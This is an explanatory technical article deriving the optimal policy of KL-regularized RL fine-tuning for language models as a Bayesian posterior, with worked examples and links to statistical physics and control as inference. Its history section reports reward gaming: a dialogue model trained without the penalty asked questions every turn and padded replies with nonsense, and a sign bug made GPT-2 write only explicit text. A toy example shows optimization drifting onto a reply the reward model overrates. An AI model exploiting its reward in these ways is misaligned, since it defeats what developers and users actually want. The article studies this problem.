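# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as Bayesian conditioning of a pretrained language model

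## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

KL-regularized reinforcement learning adjusts a language model after its initial training. Developers give each of the model's replies a numerical score, called the reward, and train the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of chat assistants use the method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward approximates human preference. Developers have also used it to train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

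The optimal solution to the objective is exactly the starting model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This has the form of a Bayesian posterior with the starting model as the prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the procedure is better understood this way, and that the reinforcement-learning description gives no reason for the penalty.

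### From next tokens to a policy

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make real text likely. It does this by minimizing the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, over a very large body of text (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

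These next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole reply. Write $x$ for the reply, $x_t$ for its $t$-th token and $x_{<t}$ for everything before that token, the prompt included. Then

$$\pi(x) = \prod_{t} \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If a language model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole reply has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt sum to one, but there are too many replies to list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different continuations of a single prompt.

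In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function from the current state to a probability distribution over actions. A language model already has this form, so fine-tuning can treat it as a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard RLHF set-up, in which the prompt is the state and the entire reply is one action. The episode ends after the reply, which receives a single reward and does not affect which prompt comes next. This description fits multi-turn conversations less well. We can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and the product formula connects the two descriptions.

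Training uses two models: the policy $\pi$, which is updated, and the reference model $\pi_0$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from which $\pi$ started. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model has most often already been through instruction tuning (supervised training on example questions and answers), and is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The "prior" in the Bayesian account therefore usually reflects a good deal of deliberate shaping, in addition to what the model learned from its original text.

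### The reward and the objective

One source of rewards is a learned reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. Ziegler and colleagues showed human labelers four replies to the same prompt and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted the reward model to these choices, taking the probability of picking reply $b$ to be $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$. A reply whose reward is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Labelers often disagreed. Two labelers picked the same reply 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on a summarization task, compared with 25% expected by chance. A reward model fitted to such data is an imperfect estimate of what people prefer.

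The other source of reward is an automatic checker, used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Using a checker removes the learned network and many of the errors that training could exploit, but it only works where a program can recognize a correct answer.

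Whichever source supplies $r(x)$, the standard objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of replies sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, scaled by a positive coefficient $\beta$. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) still treats this as the standard alignment objective for both preference training and RLVR.

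It helps to see the penalty reply by reply. Maximizing $J$ amounts to maximizing the average of a modified reward,

$$r(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, from the reward for a reply that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference model does, and it adds to the reward for a reply that the policy makes less likely. The best policy depends on the rewards and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own samples, then used $\beta = 0.1$ for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

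"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps replies varied. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. In the paper's style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance.

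### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over samples from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

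$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.$$

The gap between the two divergences grows at the extremes. If the policy stops answering "no" altogether, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ only rises to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ becomes infinite, because the reference model still produces an answer to which the policy gives no probability. The objective uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, so the penalty stays finite when the policy drops replies but becomes infinite when the policy produces replies the reference model could never produce. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero to anything, so in practice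 the penalty strongly discourages such replies without ruling them out.

Reverse KL averages over samples from the trained policy, and forward KL averages over samples from the distribution the policy is compared with. The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is therefore a reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses "reverse" this way, and so does Lambert in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. His example of a forward KL is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because its samples come from a fixed dataset.

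Vojnovic and Yun (2025) depart from this convention in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. They call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ the "direct" divergence and use "reverse" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is usually called the forward KL. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each reply against others sampled for the same prompt, and find that its penalty behaves in effect like a "reverse" KL in their sense. A reader who assumes the usual names will misread the finding. Checking which distribution the samples are drawn from avoids this confusion.

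### How the penalty came into use

The penalty is older than large language models. Control theorists had already studied KL control, in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, froze a copy, and fine-tuned a second copy with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They already called the frozen network a prior policy. Their objective was $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}$, and multiplying it by $c$ gives the modern objective, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. They did not rely on the reward alone because rules of music theory do not capture everything that makes a melody good, and the rest had to come from the data. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more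 pleasing than those of the original network. In a second application, generating text strings that encode molecules, fine-tuning increased the share of outputs that were valid molecules.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They rewarded signs that a human was enjoying a chat, such as positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter, and also rewarded the model for asking questions. A model trained without the penalty quickly learned to collect easy rewards by asking a question in every turn and always using the maximum of 30 tokens, often in sentences that made no sense. Models trained with the penalty shifted toward polite and cheerful language instead. Across five seven-point scales, human raters gave the penalized models totals of about 14 to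 14.7, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the three baselines without the penalty. Compared with the pretrained model, the penalized models drew more positive reactions from people but did not get better quality ratings, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to incomplete rewards.

Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with a pretrained transformer, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Labelers preferred continuations from the model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments the researchers set a target KL and used a controller to reach it by adjusting $\beta$ by at most 2% per step.

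A bug in that project showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent but can't correct a bad reward. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the model was still pulled toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

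OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) combined these parts into what Lambert treats as the canonical recipe: instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. ChatGPT followed the same method. RLVR was a later addition. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, ended with a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made RLVR central to its reasoning model R1, which it trained with GRPO, an algorithm that includes a KL term in its loss.

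Some language models are now trained without the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models dropped it, and that among 2026 systems, GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and Kimi K3 uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The Bayesian solution applies only to training with the penalty, so it does not cover these systems as it stands.

### Bayes' rule and a four-reply example

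Bayes' rule is the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence (the posterior) is its probability beforehand (the prior), times the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood), divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

$$P(h\mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose 30% of incoming messages are spam, and a certain phrase occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of other mail. For a message that contains the phrase, multiplying prior by likelihood gives $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ for spam and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for other mail, so the posterior probability of spam is $0.12/0.19$, or about 63%. The denominator is the same for both hypotheses and only makes the two posterior probabilities sum to one.

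In the reading of Korbak and colleagues, the replies take the place of the hypotheses, the reference model supplies the prior, and the exponentiated reward $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ serves as the evidence. A toy case makes this concrete. Take one prompt to which the reference model can give only four replies:

| Reply | Prior $\pi_0$ | Reward $r$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | poor |
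| B | 0.30 | 1 | good |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | good |
| D | 0.01 | 2 | worthless, overrated by the reward model |

B and C have the same reward, but the reference model produces B more than three times as often as C. A reward model can easily give a reply like D the wrong score, because if its training data came from the reference model, only about one sample in a hundred resembled D.

The unchanged reference model gets an average reward of $0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41$ and incurs no penalty. A policy that always gives B gets a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/0.30) \approx 1.20\beta$. One that always gives D gets 2 and incurs $\beta\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.61\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the reference model scores highest, with 0.41 against $-0.20$ for always B and $-2.61$ for always D. At $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.41, 0.88 and 1.54, so always giving D, the worthless reply, scores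 highest. At either value of $\beta$, some policy that spreads its probability over all four replies scores higher than all three.

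## The exact solution and how it follows

In the four-reply example, one policy scores higher on the objective $J$ than every other. The same formula gives the best policy for any prompt and any reward, as long as the sum $Z$ is finite:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The tilted optimum is obtained by multiplying each reply's prior probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total weight $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one. The normalizing constant $Z$ equals the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over replies sampled from the reference model.

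### Rewriting the objective

As a single sum over replies, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

Since $r(x) = \beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators add up to $Z$ instead of one. By the definition of the tilted optimum, each denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(x)$. Substituting this and separating out $\log Z$, which is the same for every reply, gives

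$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $J$ reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z$, only there. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, reach the same solution with Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus method for maximizing under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to one). The algebraic derivation is shorter and also shows that every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use this kind of shortfall, which they call regret, to measure how much worse a model does when developers train it on a substitute for the true reward.

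The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is easy to confuse with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which measures how far the policy still is from the best solution. In the four-reply example with $\beta = 1$, successful training raises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from 0 to 0.146 and lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ from 0.140 to 0. Korbak and colleagues write that $J$ is proportional to $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which leaves out the constant term $\beta\log Z$. Omitting this term does not change which policy is best, but the term is the best achievable score.

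The identity is also useful when the policy cannot reach the optimum. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing $J$ over a restricted set of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, means finding the policy in that set with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. That policy may still differ a lot from $\pi^*$.

### The normalizing constant

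$Z$ is finite if the reward has an upper bound or if there are finitely many replies, which any length limit ensures. Each prompt has its own replies and rewards, and therefore its own $Z$ and tilted optimum.

$Z$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible reply, and there are far too many to list. We could estimate $Z$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over samples from the reference model, but a few rare replies can contribute almost all of the total. In the four-reply example at $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 4.86 million, and 99.8% of it comes from D. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no D, and the estimate then averages about 8,700. Gradient training avoids this problem because the gradient of $J$ does not involve $Z$.

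### Roots in statistical physics

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$, which is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Its normalizing constant is called the partition function. The tilted optimum has the same form if we treat the reward as negative energy, $\beta$ as temperature, and the reference model's probability for each state as its initial weight.

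Maximizing $J$ also has a counterpart in statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution minimizes the free energy, the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. If the reference model gave every reply the same probability, $J$ would be the negative of this free energy, up to a constant. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the tilted optimum from the Gibbs variational principle, the general form of this result in probability theory, and traces how the optimum reappeared in other fields. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) independently derived the exponential form for control problems with KL costs, and Ziebart (2010) derived it for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform prior. According to Dymetman, researchers fine-tuning language models then largely rediscovered it.

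Physicists usually write $\beta$ for the *inverse* temperature, and some papers on language models do too, including the one by Dandapanthula and colleagues. The $e^{\beta r}$ in those papers corresponds to $e^{r/\beta}$ here, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.

### The four replies solved

At $\beta = 1$, the weights of the four replies are 0.60 for A, $0.30e \approx 0.815$ for B, $0.09e \approx 0.245$ for C and $0.01e^2 \approx 0.074$ for D. They add up to $Z \approx 1.734$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the second row of the table. The other rows follow in the same way.

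| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | Best score $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ (reference model) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.410 | 0 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.043 | 0.697 | 0.146 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.987 | 0.580 | 0.697 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.317 | 0.095 | 0.577 | 1.565 | 2.314 | 0.986 |
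| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.998 | 1.998 | 4.586 | 1.540 |

The probability of D, which the reward model overrates, rises from 1% to almost 100%. Most of the change happens over a fairly narrow range of $\beta$. D has one thirtieth of B's prior probability and a reward 1 higher, so it overtakes B when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 30, which happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.29. Halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would change a policy that usually gives B or C into one that usually gives D.

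As $1/\beta$ increases, B's probability rises and then falls. The logarithm of a reply's probability changes with $1/\beta$ at the rate $r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$, the reply's reward minus the current average. B's reward is 1, so its probability rises only while the average is below 1, and it peaks at $\beta$ just under 0.5. Even a reply with a high reward loses probability once better-scoring replies have raised the average above that reward.

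The tilted optimum also has the smallest KL from the reference model of any policy with the same average reward. Two policies with the same average reward differ in $J$ only through the penalty, so one with a smaller KL would have a higher $J$ than the optimum, which is impossible. For example, always giving B yields a reward of 1 at a KL of 1.20, while the tilted optimum with the same average reward (at $\beta \approx 0.49$) has a KL of 0.61. Developers who maximize reward within a fixed KL budget therefore arrive at the same family of solutions as those who fix $\beta$.

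### What tilting preserves

Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\;e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}.$$

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the exponentiated difference in reward as the likelihood ratio. Most of the solution's useful properties follow directly from it.

At the exact optimum, two replies with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. B and C have equal rewards, so B is 3.33 times as likely as C in every row of the table.

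A reply with zero prior probability stays at zero, however high its reward, because the penalty would be infinite if a policy could produce it. For bounded rewards, both sides of the identity for $J$ would then be minus infinity, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains. Exact zeros are rare, and enough extra reward can make up for a low but nonzero prior probability. If the reference model makes one reply a million times less likely than another, the less likely reply's reward must be higher by $\beta\log 10^6 \approx 13.8\beta$ for the two to become equally likely, which is about 1.4 when $\beta = 0.1$.

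Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because rewards affect the ratio of two responses' probabilities only through their difference. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues fitted to human choices also depends only on reward differences, so the comparisons leave the zero point of a learned reward model arbitrary. The constant does change $Z$, and therefore the best score $\beta\log Z$, so best scores are not comparable between reward models with different zero points.

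Because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, doubling all four rewards at $\beta = 1$ gives the row for $\beta = 0.5$. A developer would get the same row by training to the optimum at $\beta = 1$, making the result the new reference model, and training to the optimum again with the same reward and $\beta$. Repeated Bayesian updating works the same way, with the posterior from one observation serving as the prior for the next.

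### Right-or-wrong rewards

For the 1-or-0 rewards typical of RLVR, let $p$ be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. Tilting multiplies the weight of every right reply by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the wrong ones alone, so the tilted optimum answers correctly with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

If $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor $e^{5}$ is about 148, so the total weight of right replies rises from 0.05 to 7.42, while wrong replies keep a total weight of 0.95. The success rate becomes $7.42/8.37 \approx 0.89$.

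As $\beta$ approaches zero, the success rate approaches 1. The right replies keep their prior ratios throughout, so the policy approaches

$$\pi_0(x \mid \text{right}) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(x)/p & \text{if } x \text{ is right,}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

This distribution is the reference model conditioned on the answer being right, so the Bayesian reading is most literal here. You can sample from it by drawing replies from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and shows that, of all the policies that give only right answers, it is the closest to the reference model. With more than two reward levels, the limit is the reference model conditioned on the highest available reward, which in the four-reply example means always giving reply D.

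The limit as $\beta$ goes to zero is different from setting $\beta$ to exactly zero. Without a penalty, every policy that gives only right answers scores 1, whether it has one answer or thousands, so the objective doesn't distinguish the filtered model from the others. The filtered model also can't replace the tilted optimum in the identity for $J$, because any policy with some chance of a wrong answer, including every ordinary language model, has an infinite reverse KL to it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) does use the filtered model as an explicit training target, but approaches it with a different family of divergences.

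The same $\beta$ can produce very different success rates on different prompts. At $\beta = 0.2$, a success rate of 50% under the reference model rises to 99%, while a success rate of 0.1% rises only to 13%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and working backward to $\beta$. A target of 90% requires $\beta \approx 0.23$ if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and $\beta \approx 0.45$ if it succeeds half the time. This method requires first estimating $p$, the reference model's success rate, for example by running the checker on a batch of its samples.

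Korbak and colleagues give a similar example, a dialogue system that must never curse. Their target distribution is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is an indicator that takes the value 0 or 1. The paper prints the indicator the wrong way round, as 1 for text that contains a curse, which would produce a system that does nothing but curse. The surrounding text makes the intention clear: $b(x)$ should be 1 if the text contains no curse and 0 if it does. $Z$ is then the reference model's probability of producing curse-free text, and all such text keeps its relative probabilities.

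### How reward grows with KL

Suppose that the rewards of replies sampled from the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting preserves the ratios between replies with equal rewards, so it is enough to track the distribution of the reward itself. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and completing the square in the exponent gives

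$$-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{(r-m-\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{m}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The first term on the right describes a normal distribution with the same width and a mean that is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The remaining terms are $\log Z$. The gain in average reward is therefore $\sigma^2/\beta$. At the optimum, the KL equals the average reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$, which comes to $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

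$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the gain takes four times the KL. If all prompts share the same $\beta$, the relation also holds when averaged over prompts with different spreads, with the root mean square of their standard deviations in place of $\sigma$.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters and found this kind of square-root pattern, with reward rising roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during training. Korbak and colleagues list this among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The calculation above may explain it, assuming that the reward is close to normal under the reference model and that the policy at each stage of training is close to the tilted optimum for some value of $\beta$.

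Both assumptions are uncertain for these runs. Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and thought that the penalty might be unnecessary. If $\sigma$ were 1, the tilted optimum for that coefficient would have a KL of 500,000, whereas the KL in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the curves come from runs that stopped long before the optimum. A snapshot with a KL of 50 could match the tilted optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, a hundred times the coefficient they used, but the derivation doesn't show that training passes through that policy. The normality assumption is also hard to check at that KL, which corresponds to a gain of ten standard deviations, because a normal distribution produces values that high only about once in $10^{23}$ samples.

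Bai and colleagues proposed a more general explanation. For a small change to the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the KL in proportion to its square, so the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. This argument doesn't require the reward to be normal or the policy to be a tilt. For a slight tilt and any bounded reward, an expansion in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) implies a gain of about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and a KL of about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, the same relation as in the normal case. But this holds only when the KL is well below 1, and the training runs went far beyond that. The two explanations would be compatible if the reward were roughly a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions from different parts of a reply. Each local change could then be small while the total KL was large, and the total reward would be close to normal.

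Bai and colleagues also guessed that the square-root line might be an upper limit on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form. If the reward under the reference model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ now measures the heaviness of the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the KL itself to this limit. For a normally distributed reward, the tilted optimum reaches the square-root limit.

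A square-root curve is therefore weak evidence that a policy is near the tilted optimum. Even the four-reply example, with only three reward values, stays within 5% of the formula at every $\beta$ in the table. The formula fails for some rewards. In the right-or-wrong example with $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it predicts a gain of 0.47, but the true gain is 0.84. The slope would be a better test than the shape. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilted optimum has a slope of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with $\sigma$ measured on samples from the reference model. A policy that has also drifted in other directions will have gained less reward for the same KL.

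## From whole replies to single tokens: control as inference

Bayes' rule updates on an event, but we have not yet specified an event with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Control as inference, an approach from control theory, defines one. It also turns the formula for whole replies into a rule for choosing one token at a time, which is how language models generate text. Levine (2018) gives the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

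### An event to condition on

Suppose the reference model writes a reply $x$, and a biased coin then decides the value of a binary variable $O$, called the optimality variable. The coin gives $O=1$ with probability

$$p(O=1\mid x) = e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any reply can get. The best reply always gets $O=1$, and a reply whose reward is lower by $\beta$ gets it about 37% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of replies for which the coin came up 1:

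$$p(x\mid O=1) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}}{p(O=1)} = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} = \pi^*(x).$$

The factor $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$ appears above and below the line and cancels. Conditioning the reference model on $O=1$ therefore gives exactly the tilted optimum.

In the four-reply example at $\beta=1$, the coin gives $O=1$ with probability 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and C, and 1 for D. Averaged over the reference model's replies, the probability of $O=1$ is 0.235. Reply A contributes $0.60\times0.135\approx0.081$ of that, so its posterior probability given $O=1$ is $0.081/0.235\approx0.346$, the same as before.

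The construction needs an upper bound on the reward. The weight $e^{r/\beta}$ exceeds 1 for any positive reward, so it can't be used directly as a probability. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ from the reward fixes this, but no constant is large enough if rewards can be arbitrarily high. The tilted optimum still exists then if $Z$ is finite, as it is for normally distributed rewards. Levine points out that we can then drop $O$ and attach the weight directly to each outcome. The calculations stay the same, but there is no longer an event to condition on. If length is limited, a highest reward always exists, and we don't need to know its value because it cancels.

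Levine concedes that this definition of $O$ can seem arbitrary at first. For some rewards, though, $O=1$ has an ordinary meaning. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta=1$, the coin gives $O=1$ with exactly that probability, and the tilted optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With right-or-wrong rewards and $\beta=0.2$, the coin gives $O=1$ always for a right answer and 0.7% of the time for a wrong one. As $\beta$ falls to zero, $O=1$ comes to mean that the answer is right. For a score from a learned reward model, $O=1$ is harder to interpret beyond its definition.

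### The objective as a lower bound

Statisticians call $\log p(O=1)$ the log evidence. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every reply some probability, we can write it as

$$\log p(O=1) = \log \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\pi_0(x)\,p(O=1\mid x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

This is the logarithm of an average over the policy's replies. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

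$$\log p(O=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(x)\,p(O=1\mid x)}{\pi(x)}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-r_{\max}}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it equals $(J(\pi)-r_{\max})/\beta$. Maximizing the KL-regularized objective is therefore the same as maximizing the ELBO. The two sides differ by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is the shortfall from the derivation for whole replies divided by $\beta$.

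For the four replies at $\beta=1$, the log evidence is $\log 0.235\approx-1.45$. The reference model gives a bound of $-1.59$, always replying with B gives $-2.20$, and always replying with D gives $-4.61$. Only the tilted optimum reaches $-1.45$. Training tightens the bound but doesn't change the evidence, which depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$.

This procedure is called variational inference. When a posterior is too hard to compute, statisticians choose a family of distributions they can work with and look for the member with the highest ELBO. For a language model, the family is the set of policies the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues base their interpretation of RLHF on its match with variational inference, because the KL penalty then follows from the inference problem instead of being added as a safeguard.

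### Soft values for unfinished replies

To write a reply from the tilted optimum, we need the probability of each next token. Let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the text written so far. Adding up the tilted optimum over all replies that begin with $s$ gives the prefix's total probability:

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_0(s)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right].$$

The average runs over the ways the reference model might complete the reply. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, is called the soft value of the prefix:

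$$V(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right].$$

Let $sa$ be the prefix with token $a$ added. The probability of $a$ after $s$ is $\pi^*(sa)/\pi^*(s)$, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\;e^{(V(sa)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

The token-level rule multiplies each token's probability under $\pi_0$ by $e^{\Delta V/\beta}$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in soft value from adding that token. The soft value is $\beta\log Z$ before any token has been written and equals the reward once the reply is complete. When we multiply the token probabilities together, the intermediate values cancel and leave $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, which is the same distribution as the formula for whole replies gives.

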